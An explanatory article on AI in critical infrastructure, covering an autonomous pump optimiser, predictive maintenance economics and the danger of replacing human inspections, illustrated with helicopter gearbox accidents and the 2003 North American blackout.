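# AI in critical infrastructure, from predictive maintenance to autonomous control

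## How infrastructure is controlled and where AI fits in

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, aviation and rail. Computers have monitored and run much of the equipment in these systems for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer addition, and the amount of control it has varies. Some AI systems forecast when a part will wear out, others draft schedules for people to approve, and a few directly control pumps, valves, power flows or routes.

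A single pumping station could use AI for everything from predictive maintenance to autonomous control. The station at Sugarloaf Reservoir, in the hills north-east of Melbourne, pumps raw water into the Winneke treatment plant, which supplies the city's northern and western suburbs. It has six pumps, three with 1.6-megawatt motors and three with 375-kilowatt motors. A hypothetical failure forecaster there would use vibration and temperature readings from the pumps to estimate which bearing will fail next month. A scheduler, also hypothetical, would draft the next day's pumping plan for the duty operator to accept, edit or reject. Melbourne Water, the local utility, has used a real AI pump optimiser at the station since early 2018. It chooses which pumps run and how fast, and the motors change speed without anyone's approval.

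### The control loop

A control loop is the repeated cycle of measuring a process, deciding on a change and making it. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the loop's parts in its 2023 guide to industrial system security. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the reading with a set point, the value operators want, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor, makes the correction. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can be nested, so that the output of one becomes the set point of another.

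The failure forecaster is outside this loop, so the water keeps flowing if the forecaster breaks down. It receives a copy of the measurements and sends its result to a maintenance planner, who orders a part and books a crew. This is predictive maintenance, the use of sensor data to forecast when equipment will fail so that people can repair it before then.

The scheduler takes over the analysis before a decision, but a person still decides. Engineers call this kind of tool an advisory system. The pump optimiser takes over the decision too. It has control authority, which is the power to change a physical process or a route without a person approving each change.

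Russell Riding, who leads automation delivery at Melbourne Water, has described the optimiser, which is a fairly simple program. In 2017 an analyst at the utility collected seven years of station records on reservoir level, flow through the plant, pump availability and pump speed. The program searches those records for the combination of pumps and speeds that delivers the required flow with the least energy per megalitre. It repeats the search whenever operators request a different flow, or when the reservoir level or the set of working pumps changes. It then writes its choice into the memory of the station's programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that drives the pumps, and the PLC acts on it.

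Before this, whichever operator was on duty chose the pumps and their speeds, according to iTnews' *Benchmark Awards 2019 Finalists*. AI for Good, a United Nations platform, says the new settings go straight to the pumps with no human intervention. Riding puts the saving at about 20 per cent of the station's electricity, or $200,000 a year. Part of the saving came because the optimiser runs several pumps when the reservoir is high, where operators had traditionally run one, a practice some people at first doubted. The three original pumps suited a low reservoir because their designers had wrongly expected it to be low most of the time.

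The optimiser's authority is narrow, though. Operators still decide how much water the plant receives. The PLC keeps base control of the pumps and rejects erroneous values from the optimiser. It also shuts a pump down on a critical alarm, and the optimiser then picks the next most efficient one. The optimiser runs a counter, and if the PLC detects that the counter has stopped, it raises an alarm and returns the station to its normal automatic control.

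### Controllers, control rooms and safety functions

The sensors, the PLC and the optimiser's computer are all operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST also includes systems in which the sensor isn't connected to an actuator and a person responds instead, such as a temperature alarm in a server room that only prompts somebody to switch on a second air conditioner.

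PLCs and similar local controllers handle fast control on site. Operators supervise them from a control room, which for water networks, pipelines, railways and power grids usually runs on a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. SCADA gathers readings from scattered sites, displays them to operators and sends commands back. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new set points as required.

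An ordinary controller keeps the process where operators want it, while a safety function acts only when the process crosses a fixed threshold, forcing it into a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without harm. For a reservoir about to overflow, that means stopping the pumps. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants use a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators. Designers traditionally kept it physically apart from the control system, so that a fault in the controls could not disable the shutdown. NIST notes that some newer designs join the two, sometimes in a single device from one vendor. Smaller installations often have less separation; at Sugarloaf, according to Riding, the same PLC both runs the pumps and trips them.

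The Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri had separate sensors for everyday control and emergency protection, and both sets failed on December 14, 2005. The plant's pumps filled a mountaintop reservoir under conventional automatic control. One set of sensors measured the water level for everyday operation, while probes near the rim were meant to stop the pumps in an emergency, once less than two feet of wall remained above the water. RIZZO, an engineering firm that examined the failure, reasoned that losing the everyday sensors might cause operating problems but would not much affect the dam's safety, provided the overflow protection worked. The everyday sensors had come loose from their mountings and read low, and the probes sat higher than the lowest point of the wall, so the water spilled over before it reached them. The embankment gave way and the reservoir emptied in 25 minutes.

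### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort OT and business computing into levels, from field devices at level 0 to company networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, gives examples of established and potential AI uses at each level. The table lists these uses beside the pumping station's equipment.

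| Level | What it contains | At the pumping station | AI uses listed by CISA and its partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level gauge, flow meter, pump motors | Supplying data to train models or to spot significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The PLC | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and maintaining a known safe state |
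| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | The operators' screens and alarms | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past readings) and site management systems | Years of flow and speed records | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Budgets, work orders | Workflow improvement with language models and agents; analysis of OT and IT data together, including threat detection |

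Most of these entries describe AI that reads data and reports on it. Only the level 1 examples come close to control. Melbourne's optimiser has no obvious row because it uses the kind of records that belong at level 3 and writes to a controller at level 1. The level alone also does not show how much authority a piece of software has, or whether anyone still checks its output. Elsewhere, the agencies distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control, and they urge caution with active systems.

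### Four kinds of AI

Predictive machine learning finds patterns in past data and uses them to estimate quantities such as the chance that a pump will fail within 30 days. The failure forecaster and most of the uses in levels 0 to 3 of the table work this way.

Reinforcement learning software tries actions, often in a simulator, receives a score for the results and shifts towards actions that score well. The benchmark *Gym4ReaL* (2025) includes a simulated town water network in which a program of this type runs the pumps. It compares the program with baselines that include the network's default rules, which switch the pumps according to the level in a tank. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes commercial software, launched in 2026, that learns from a year or two of a utility's records and then keeps adjusting pumps, chemical dosing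 or aeration on top of the existing controls. The company's founders say nobody has time to change a dosing rate by hand every five minutes. They still let operators take manual control, because operators may know about events that are missing from the software's data, such as a big football game that evening. The founders' estimate that one new customer will save 15 or 20 per cent of its power bill still comes from simulation.

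Large language models learn from text and respond to requests in ordinary language. Developers usually build some randomness into them, so the same question can produce different answers, which is a drawback in systems that control equipment such as valves. CISA and its partners place them mainly on business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

Agents are programs that process data, choose steps and carry them out through other software, often using a language model to make the choices. A guest column in Water Online (2026) sketches an agent for leaks that detects unusual night-time flow, checks the signal against acoustic sensors, looks up the pipe's material and age, drafts a work order and sends it to the distribution manager for approval. *WaterAdmin* (2026) goes further in simulation, testing AI agents on a model network of 97 nodes with controllable pumps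 and valves, though the simulator's own fixed rules control the pumps associated with the storage tanks.

The kind of AI does not determine how much authority it has. The leak agent uses the newest of these techniques but stops and waits for a manager, while a simple predictive model wired to a breaker would operate it without human approval.

### Automation without AI

Machines acted without human approval long before AI was used in infrastructure. An aircraft autopilot holds altitude and heading without the pilot approving each movement of the controls. A protective relay opens a breaker when it detects a fault on a power line, following its local programming without an instruction from the control centre. NIST gives speed and consistency as reasons for using such devices, since people may be unable to respond reliably in the time a process allows. In the railway example in NIST's guide,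 the control system can stop a train before it enters a section that is flooded or occupied by another train.

Pumping stations have the same history. The US Department of the Army's design manual *Water Supply* (1992) covers automatic flow and speed control, cut-offs for excess pressure, and unattended stations where a valve closes by itself when the pump stops. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Booster Pumps* rule requires stations to have automatic equipment that prevents a pump from lowering pressure anywhere in the network below 20 pounds per square inch. The board's companion rule, *Automatic and Remote-Controlled Stations*, generally requires an automatic station to signal when it is out of service.

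These devices differ from AI in where their behaviour comes from. An engineer chose the relay's threshold, wrote it down and can test the relay just above and just below it. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, and there may be no line of code that explains a particular output. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a 2023 survey, draws a similar boundary between SCADA, which carries out operations programmed in advance, and AI, which learns and recommends new ones. CISA and its partners use a broader definition that also counts ladder logic, the standard way of programming a PLC, as AI that doesn't learn. By that definition, a great many ordinary pumping stations have run on AI for decades, which leaves nothing to compare AI with. The narrower definition, which requires learning, is more useful for questions of safety. Melbourne's optimiser only just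 meets it, because its search is simple but its choices are based on seven years of data.

Conventional automation is therefore the baseline for judging AI. It already acts alone, and as Taum Sauk showed, it can fail badly.

### Where the danger might begin

So far, AI is more widely used in planning than in operation, at least on power grids. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70 per cent of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning. Only 23 per cent used it in daily operations, which include forecasting demand. Operators preferred to keep software in an advisory role for critical decisions. Water utilities were further behind. In a 2023 survey, 12 of the 49 large US utilities that responded had used AI in some form, and none had a fully integrated, ongoing application. Only 13 per cent of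 the utilities contacted responded, and the study predates ChatGPT, so the figures give only a rough picture of AI use at the time.

The operators' caution fits the intuitive view that the danger begins when AI gains control authority, because a wrong forecast does not itself move a valve.

The dangerous step may be removing an independent check, which can happen while the AI only forecasts, rather than moving from forecasting to control. Suppose a technician at the pumping station has always opened each pump twice a year to look at the bearings. The failure forecaster does well for two years, and the utility cancels the inspections to save money. The forecaster still cannot control any equipment, but if it misses a fault, there is now one fewer person to catch it before the pump breaks. The optimiser, meanwhile, sets the pumps all day, but the PLC rejects its bad values.

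## Predictive maintenance and what it saves

Without software that predicts pump failures, a utility can repair pumps after they break or service them at fixed intervals. Fixed-interval servicing prevents many breakdowns but discards usable parts. Good predictions reduce both the breakdowns and the waste. As long as technicians keep opening every pump twice a year, though, the software is an extra check on top of those inspections.

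### From sensor to work order

The method starts with a history of readings. A vibration sensor on a pump's bearing can record thousands of values a second, so software condenses them into a few features. A common one is the vibration spectrum, which shows how strong the vibration is at each frequency. When a ball in the bearing rolls over a pit in the metal, it makes a small knock. At a steady shaft speed, the knocks repeat at a regular rate and show up in the spectrum as a peak at a predictable frequency, even when noise hides them in the raw signal.

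Vibration sensors are impractical on pumps submerged in sewage, so the English utility Yorkshire Water uses a system from the company Samotics that measures the current and voltage feeding each motor. The system detects faults including blockages, airlocks and misaligned parts, according to Water Industry Journal's *Yorkshire Water scales AI-driven asset monitoring*. Anglian Water, in the east of England, has level sensors in its sewers. Software from the company StormHarvester learns the usual rise and fall at each site and compares new readings with local rainfall forecasts, according to Smart Water Magazine's *Seeing the unseen*. It raises an alarm when the level rises in dry weather, but not when a storm explains the rise.

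The software can use these readings in two ways. Anomaly detection learns the machine's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. It can work without any examples of failure, but it doesn't estimate how long the machine will last. The second way is to estimate remaining useful life, the time left before the machine fails. Because that estimate is uncertain, it is best expressed as a set of probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance of failure within 30 days. Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* that models of this kind need enough records of machines that ran until they failed.

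An engineer then sets the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but produces more false alarms, and the number of false alarms grows with the number of sensors. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers an extreme case, a data centre in space with 100,000 sensor channels, each tested once a second, or 8.64 billion tests a day. To limit chance false alarms to one every ten days, only about one test in 86 billion can raise one. That requires a threshold almost seven standard deviations from normal, so a slowly developing fault can go unnoticed. The paper instead recommends layering hard limits for immediate dangers, checks on whether a change persists, and comparisons across the fleet for long-term wear.

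The last step is a work order. At Yorkshire Water, a sewer alarm goes to the central control room, which sends someone to find out why the level has risen (Water Industry Journal, *£53m AI sewer monitoring programme predicts great result*). The warning has to come early enough for the work to be done. The operator of the Porto metro wanted at least two hours' warning, enough to take a train off the tracks safely before it stopped working (Veloso et al., 2022, *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance*). If a pump's replacement bearing takes six weeks to arrive, the warning has to come much earlier.

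### Why failure data are scarce

The Porto dataset contains three catastrophic failures: two air leaks and an oil leak. Such small numbers are normal because engineers design important equipment not to fail. *SurvCF(t)* (2026), a paper on explaining failure forecasts, notes that many records end with the machine still running. Statisticians call these records censored, because the failure will come at some unknown time after the last reading. If a developer treats the last reading as a failure, or discards the record, the model will tend to underestimate how long machines last.

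The worst failures can be missing from the data used to train a predictive maintenance model. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which discusses military equipment, warns that a catastrophic failure often destroys the data along with the machine, so a model learns mostly from mishaps that the equipment survived.

Scarcity also makes testing hard. A model that detects only half of all failures would still catch all three failures in a dataset like Porto's one time in eight. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on simulation, especially C-MAPSS, a public dataset of simulated turbofan engines wearing out. Real aircraft data are starting to appear. *Pneuma* (2026) is the first large public benchmark built from sensor records of mainline commercial aircraft, with fault labels from actual maintenance logs. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026)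 also uses in-service records, but omits the aircraft type and fleet size because of a confidentiality agreement. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) tests another approach, which is to train a model on data from machines with recorded faults and apply it to machines without any.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Suppose a repair costs *c* and prevents a failure that would cost *L*. If the forecast probability of failure is *p*, leaving the machine alone costs *pL* on average, while repairing it costs *c* whether or not it would have failed. The repair is worth doing when *pL* is greater than *c*, or

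*p* > *c*/*L*.

For a $2,000 repair and a $100,000 failure, the threshold is 2 per cent. *L*, the cost of failure, includes more than the broken part. An airline that has to remove a cabin compressor without warning also pays for disrupted schedules, crew reassignments and passenger compensation, according to *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*.

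Suppose a utility has 1,000 pumps, of which 10 will fail this month. Without forecasts or preventive repairs, it loses 10 × $100,000, or $1,000,000. Servicing every pump would cost more, at $2,000,000, because the average pump's 1 per cent chance of failing is below the threshold at which servicing is worth the money.

A model that detects 90 per cent of coming failures and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of healthy pumps would flag 9 of the 10 failing pumps and about 49 of the 990 healthy ones. Repairing these 58 or so pumps costs about $117,000, and the one missed failure costs $100,000. The total of about $217,000 is a saving of more than three quarters, even though roughly 85 per cent of the alarms were false. A flagged pump has about a 15 per cent chance of failing, which is well over the threshold for repair, while an unflagged pump's chance of about 0.1 per cent is below it.

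The gain depends heavily on the inputs:

| Cost of a failure | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Cost without model | Cost with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5% | about 58 | $1,000,000 | $217,000 |
| $100,000 | 50% | 504 | $1,000,000 | $1,108,000 |
| $20,000 | 5% | about 58 | $200,000 | $137,000 |
| $20,000 | 10% | 108 | $200,000 | $236,000 |
| $10,000 | 5% | about 58 | $100,000 | $127,000 |

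With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the model loses money if a failure costs less than $13,000. If a failure costs $100,000, the model still pays for itself with false alarms on almost 45 per cent of healthy pumps. At $20,000 per failure, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 10 per cent turns the saving into a loss.

Which of two models is better also depends on what their errors cost. In *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, one detector was cheaper than a rival only if a false alarm cost more than about half as much as missing a stretch of faulty readings. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 990 of the 1,000 pumps, or 99 per cent, yet miss every fault.

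The *c*/*L* rule is a simplification. Kamariotis and colleagues explain that it compares the repair only with the risk up to the next decision, and ignores that a new part will, on average, cost less to maintain afterwards. A worn pump that survives this month will probably need the same repair soon anyway, so the best threshold is often lower than *c*/*L*. It is better to minimize the long-run cost per unit of time, over many replacements. Koutas and Straub (2025), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, include those later costs in their rules. On simulated data, including C-MAPSS, the rules performed about as well as thresholds tuned on failure records, and were less prone to overfitting when such records were few. They add that practitioners prefer simple rules like these to black-box decision software because engineers can understand them.

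### What operators have reported

In the example, we know that 10 pumps will fail. A real utility that repairs a pump never finds out whether the pump would have failed otherwise, so any count of prevented failures relies partly on judgement.

The airline easyJet has one of the longer records of using predictive maintenance. *PAM Dublin 2025* (Aviation Business News, 2025) reports a conference talk by Aidan Kearney, its head of maintenance operations, who said the practice had avoided 1,343 cancellations, 171 major delays and 662 minor ones between January 2019 and September 2025. That is about 17 cancellations a month, in a fleet that now numbers around 350 aircraft. The airline had 22 models in live use and another 60 in calibration. easyJet produced these counts itself, without a comparison group of unmonitored aircraft. Kearney also said that the share of flights leaving without a technical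 delay or cancellation had held at 99.57 per cent as the fleet grew. Predictive maintenance might still have helped, since the consultancy BCG found that maintenance-related cancellations per thousand departures had doubled or tripled across airlines since the start of the pandemic. Boeing advertises $1.2 million in monthly savings for users of its monitoring service, but this is a vendor's claim.

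Water offers the most useful comparison, because Anglian Water's *Pollution Incident Reduction Plan 2026* (2026), which the law now requires, lists AI-assisted monitoring beside ordinary maintenance. The company estimates that 25,000 sewer monitors prevented 24 pollution incidents in 2025, about one for every thousand monitors. Planned cleaning of 300 kilometres of high-risk sewers prevented 28. At pumping stations, expanded condition monitoring prevented 6 incidents and two extra data analysts watching pump performance prevented 5, while finishing 17 jobs on known risks left over from 2024 prevented 37. These figures are also the company's own estimates. The monitor programme was incomplete, and blockages still caused 138 incidents that year.

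Anglian Water's overall pollution figures don't show how much the monitors helped. Pollution incidents from its wastewater system fell from 437 in 2024 to 371 in 2025, but 2025 was exceptionally dry, and incidents from overloaded sewers fell by 71 per cent. Serious incidents rose from 7 to 12, the company reported in its summary of the year.

In the vendor's account, reported by Smart Water Magazine, crews confirmed about 70 per cent of the predicted blockages and completed more than 5,000 clearance jobs after the programme began in 2023. Few of those blockages would necessarily have polluted a river. UNITRACC's *AI Successfully Detects Blockage Formations for Wessex Water* reports that a three-month trial of the same company's software found more than 60 early blockages, at least two of which would likely have caused pollution. Valuing every cleared blockage at the cost of a spill would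 inflate *L* and therefore the estimated savings.

Yorkshire Water's figures look much stronger. Samotics' system covers about 2,500 of the utility's assets, and Water Industry Journal credits it with detecting 726 developing faults, preventing 40 pollution events and delivering £12.87 million in value, a return of 571 per cent. That is about £17,700 a fault. The journal also reports that an unnamed independent body validated the system at 97 per cent accuracy, with fewer than 1 per cent false positives. The article reads like a press release, and most of its numbers have no stated baseline. The utility's total pollution incidents still rose above target to 49.75 per 10,000 kilometres of sewer, according to Yorkshire Water's *First year of AMP8 supported by highest levels of investment*. Both results can be true, because the pumps are only part of the network and extra monitoring may reveal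 spills that nobody would have noticed before.

The best-described rail trial measured detection rather than savings. Engadget's *MTA strapped Google Pixels to subway cars to spot track defects* reports that six Google Pixel phones recorded sound and vibration on four New York subway cars between September 2024 and January 2025. The system found 92 per cent of the defect locations that human inspectors had found, according to Google, which built the prototype with the city's transit authority. The authority's announcement, MTA (2025), gives no false-alarm rate, so we can't calculate what the alarms would cost. *Track Component Failure Detection Using Data Analytics* (2025) gives a preliminary estimate that a railway could save 10 to 20 per cent of its maintenance costs, based on an assumed cut of 20 to 40 per cent in unnecessary and emergency visits.

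Comparable savings figures from energy companies are hard to find. Wind turbine researchers are still working on the more basic problem of unreliable readings. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) found that only a small fraction of studies explicitly handle abnormal or erroneous data from turbines' control systems. *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines* (2026) describes faulty vibration signals entering diagnostic models unscreened, causing both false alarms and missed faults. Any claimed saving from turbine monitoring depends on how its developers handled bad data.

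Independent figures may be rare partly because few people have a motive to produce them. *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (2026) examined a related case in New York State, where water utilities use models to predict which buried pipes contain lead. The vendor is best placed to check the model, and the utility has little incentive to fund a check that might invalidate an inventory it has already filed. Half of the water systems that used a model recorded the same prediction for every pipe. The audit covers what utilities filed, so the fault may lie in the record-keeping rather than the models.

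Taken together, the operators' reports make it likely that predictive maintenance prevents some failures and saves some money. They don't support a general percentage.

### Why mistakes are usually cheap

A false alarm requires only an inspection, which often costs less than a repair. In the example of the 1,000 pumps, the utility repaired every flagged pump without inspecting it first. If a technician first checks each one for $300 and always recognises a real fault, the bill falls from $217,000 to about $136,000. There is usually time to check. Samotics' system often detects faults weeks before they would otherwise become visible, and in one case that Smart Water Magazine describes, a crew went out the day after a sewer alarm, found rags in the pipe and cleared them. In New York, inspectors walk the track to verify the faults that the phones flag.

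A missed failure is more serious because it can spill sewage or ground an aircraft. But if scheduled inspections continue, a miss leaves the operator roughly as well off as it would have been without a model. The operator loses that protection if it drops the inspections, which Boeing already offers as an option on some fleets.

### How the forecasts get worse

A model that worked well in its first year can deteriorate without any change to its code. One cause is drift, which occurs when conditions move away from those in the training data and old patterns no longer predict failure. At Sugarloaf, Melbourne Water's optimiser began running several pumps where operators had run one, so a forecaster trained on the earlier records would have received combinations of speed and vibration that were not in its training data. Weather can also cause drift in a sewer model. Anglian found that the dry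 conditions of 2025 let sediment, fat and wipes build up in its pipes, so a water level that was harmless in a wet year might have indicated a growing blockage.

Replacing a sensor can cause the same problem suddenly. The new sensor may be more sensitive, or a technician may mount it a few centimetres away, and the readings jump although the pump hasn't changed. The model may then report a fault that isn't there, or the offset may hide a real one. Sensors fail often enough for this to matter. The Wessex Water trial detected more than 60 telemetry and sensor faults, about the same as the number of blockages it detected.

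If 85 per cent of alarms are false, as in the pump example, staff can develop alarm fatigue, start to treat every alarm as false, and respond to fewer faults than the detection rate suggests. At Anglian's Stifford pumping station in August 2025, a fault sent wastewater into a river for about 18 hours and killed fish. Staff were slow to identify the fault because of an earlier note in the system to ignore certain alarms. The Anglian Water plan doesn't attribute those alarms to a predictive model, but staff can dismiss a model's warnings just as easily.

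Filtering helps, but a filter that suppresses alarms during storms could also suppress the alarm for a blockage that forms during one. StormHarvester says its software cut control-room alarms at Wessex Water by 97 per cent and missed no blockages, according to UNITRACC's *StormHarvester Joins Wessex Water in Biggest Ever AI Wastewater Network Rollout*. This is a vendor's result from a short trial.

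Good maintenance also prevents the failures that a model needs to learn from. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) illustrates the problem with three machines. The first runs until it fails, so its whole history is usable. The second is repaired halfway through, which postpones its failure and makes its early readings misleading. The third never fails, so simple methods that learn from time to failure can't use its records. The more often crews act on alarms, the more the records resemble those of the second and third machines. If a developer retrains the model on them without accounting for the repairs, the data will show strong vibration followed by years of trouble-free running, and the model may learn that strong vibration is harmless. To prevent this, the technician who replaces a bearing after an alarm has to examine the old one and record whether it was damaged.

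## When a forecast or an alarm replaces a human check

If the utility cancelled its twice-yearly pump inspections because it trusted the failure forecaster, it would be taking a maintenance credit, which is permission to drop or postpone a scheduled inspection because the people responsible trust a monitoring system instead. The forecaster would be just as accurate as when it was used alongside inspections, but many more failures would be missed.

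### What the average hides

In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 pumps will fail this month, and the model detects 90 per cent of coming failures. Suppose inspections catch 80 per cent, and technicians find the faults the model misses as easily as any others.

| Checks in use | Missed failures per month |
|---|---|
| Inspections only | 10 × 0.2 = 2 |
| Model and inspections | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
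| Model only | 10 × 0.1 = 1 |

If a utility that already has both checks kept only the model, its missed failures would rise fivefold, from 0.2 a month to 1. A manager who compares only the first row with the last will overlook this increase and conclude that the model halves missed failures and saves the technicians' time.

The averages also don't show which failures the model misses. Suppose one of the 10 failures each month is of a kind that doesn't affect the vibration or temperature readings, and the model catches the other nine. Its detection rate is still 90 per cent, and every number in the table stays the same. But for that kind of failure, dropping the inspections raises the share missed from 20 per cent to 100 per cent.

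This matters most if the invisible failure is also the expensive one. If it costs $1 million and the others cost $100,000 each, inspections alone miss an average of 1.8 ordinary failures and 0.2 invisible ones a month, a loss of $380,000. The model alone misses only the invisible one, a loss of $1 million. Excluding the cost of the checks, inspections alone lead to smaller losses than the model alone whenever the invisible failure costs more than $225,000.

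Keeping both checks helps more when the technicians and the model miss different faults. If they overlook the same ones, the two together could still miss one failure a month. The inspections also show how good the model is, because a technician can find a worn bearing in a pump that the model rated healthy before the pump breaks. Once the inspections stop, the utility learns about the model's misses from breakdowns, which is tolerable for most pumps but would not be for a helicopter's gearbox.

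### Two helicopter gearboxes

On 1 April 2009, a Super Puma helicopter (registration G-REDL) was flying from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen when its main gearbox broke up and the rotor came off. All 16 people on board died. On 29 April 2016, a later version of the Super Puma, LN-OJF, lost its rotor in the same way near Turøy in Norway, killing 13. In both gearboxes, a fatigue crack had split one of the eight planet gears, which circle a central gear in the last stage before the rotor.

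Both helicopters carried a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), which analyses vibration for signs of wear. Neither system used modern machine learning. G-REDL's system calculated a fixed set of indicators and compared some of them with thresholds. Only 18 of the 98 indicators for the planet-gear section had thresholds, and none of those 18 covered the bearings, according to the British investigators Jarvis and Sleight (2011) in *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*.

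HUMS had not formally replaced an inspection either. The UK had required vibration monitoring on larger passenger helicopters since 1999, but the industry treated it as advisory. The manufacturer relied mainly on chip detectors to find a failing planet gear. These are magnets that collect flakes of metal from the oil. The detector beside the planet gears was wired to HUMS, and engineers also had to inspect it by eye every 25 flying hours.

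Monitoring replaced a closer inspection only in the last week. On 25 March an engineer found a flake almost 3 millimetres long on that detector. The maintenance manual called for opening the planet-gear section. But the manufacturer's specialists, consulted by phone and email, believed that the particles had come from another part of the gearbox, and the operator's engineers took their advice as complete. The engineers mistook the flake for harmless plating, cancelled a planned gearbox replacement and put the helicopter on extra monitoring. They checked the detectors and downloaded the HUMS data each time it returned to Aberdeen, and found nothing for 31 flying hours. Jarvis and Sleight established that the flake had come from the gear that failed.

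Better software would probably not have helped, because a model can't detect a fault that leaves its inputs unchanged. After the crash, GE Aviation ran G-REDL's vibration data through an anomaly-detection model built from the normal behaviour of the fleet. This method had outperformed the usual thresholds in trials, but it found no sign of the failing gear. Some of the bearing indicators were invalid because HUMS used the wrong gear ratios, so the test was imperfect.

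LN-OJF is a clearer example than G-REDL, where people misread a real warning. AIBN's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018), the official Norwegian investigation, found no fault in the operator's maintenance, and the crew received no warning. When the helicopter was certified, regulators and the manufacturer had assumed that a planet gear damaged in this way would shed flakes, and that someone would detect them before the gear broke. In LN-OJF the crack grew beneath the surface instead. The damaged area shed only 28 square millimetres of metal before the accident, and the detection system picked up just 12 per cent of particles from that part of the gearbox. Even detecting every particle might not have been enough, because the particle-analysis procedure used on G-REDL in 2009 had a limit of 50 square millimetres.

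AIBN also concluded that this HUMS design could not detect a fatigue fracture in these gears. Vibration monitoring and metal-debris monitoring rely on different physics, but both were poor at detecting the same fault. Counting them as two independent checks, as in the pump table, would have greatly overstated the protection they gave.

Earlier evidence had counted against the assumption about flakes. A planet gear removed in 2005 had cracks running below its surface, but the laboratory that examined it didn't recognise them as unusual. Fewer than 10 per cent of the gears reached their intended operating time, and the manufacturer did not systematically examine the rejected ones. After the G-REDL accident, the manufacturer tightened inspections and removed a ring of magnets that had been trapping flakes before they could reach another detector. Vertical, a helicopter magazine, quotes the Norwegian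 finding that the manufacturer regarded the first accident as mainly a maintenance error. That diagnosis led to better use of the detectors, although the detectors themselves were part of the problem.

After LN-OJF, regulators went further and required operators to remove one supplier's planet gears, retire the rest sooner, fit a magnetic plug that collects particles upstream of the oil cooler, and inspect the detectors and filters repeatedly. AIBN recommended a design rule that no failure inside a gearbox should be catastrophic, because a good enough warning system might not be possible. In 2018, AIBN still could not rule out undetectable cracks in the gears that remained in service.

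### When silence looks normal

Some of G-REDL's warnings never reached anyone. On 24 March, the day before the engineer found the flake, HUMS recorded 667 chip warnings. The data card had not closed down correctly, perhaps because it was full, so the ground computer displayed no alerts and printed no health report. On the last flight, HUMS recorded another chip warning about three minutes before the first cockpit warning, but the pilots couldn't have known because that detector had no cockpit indicator.

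A similar failure on a power grid contributed to the largest blackout in North American history. At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without notifying the operators. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major transmission lines touched trees and switched off. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Because the operators saw no alarms, they assumed the grid was healthy.

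Neighbouring grid organisations and customers phoned to report signs of trouble. The operators discounted the calls because they trusted their screens, according to The Register (2004). It quotes the US-Canada task force's finding that the operators "made no alternate arrangements to monitor the system". They began to understand the situation at about 15:45, an hour and a half after the alarms failed. The regional coordinator, which might have caught the problem from outside, also had trouble with its analysis software. The failures spread, and 50 million people lost power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

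The alarm software was not AI and had no control over the grid. FirstEnergy's operators could still act throughout. The task force's final report concluded that they could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. But they had no reason to do so while they believed nothing was wrong. The task force's first recommendation was to make the grid's voluntary reliability rules mandatory.

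In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, which set those rules, objects to naming the failed alarm processor as a cause. It blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, which is fair, since all software eventually fails and an organisation can plan for that. The blackout is still strong evidence that losing a system that only provides information can be as dangerous as a bad command, if people have stopped checking by other means.

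An alarm that detects 99 per cent of faults while it is running, but is down 5 per cent of the time, misses about 6 per cent of faults (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). Most of those misses come from the downtime and won't appear in a test of the model's accuracy. One remedy is a regular signal that the monitor is running. Melbourne Water's pump optimiser has one, the counter that the PLC checks. A failure forecaster needs the same kind of signal if operators are to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign that the equipment is healthy.

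### The case for dropping inspections

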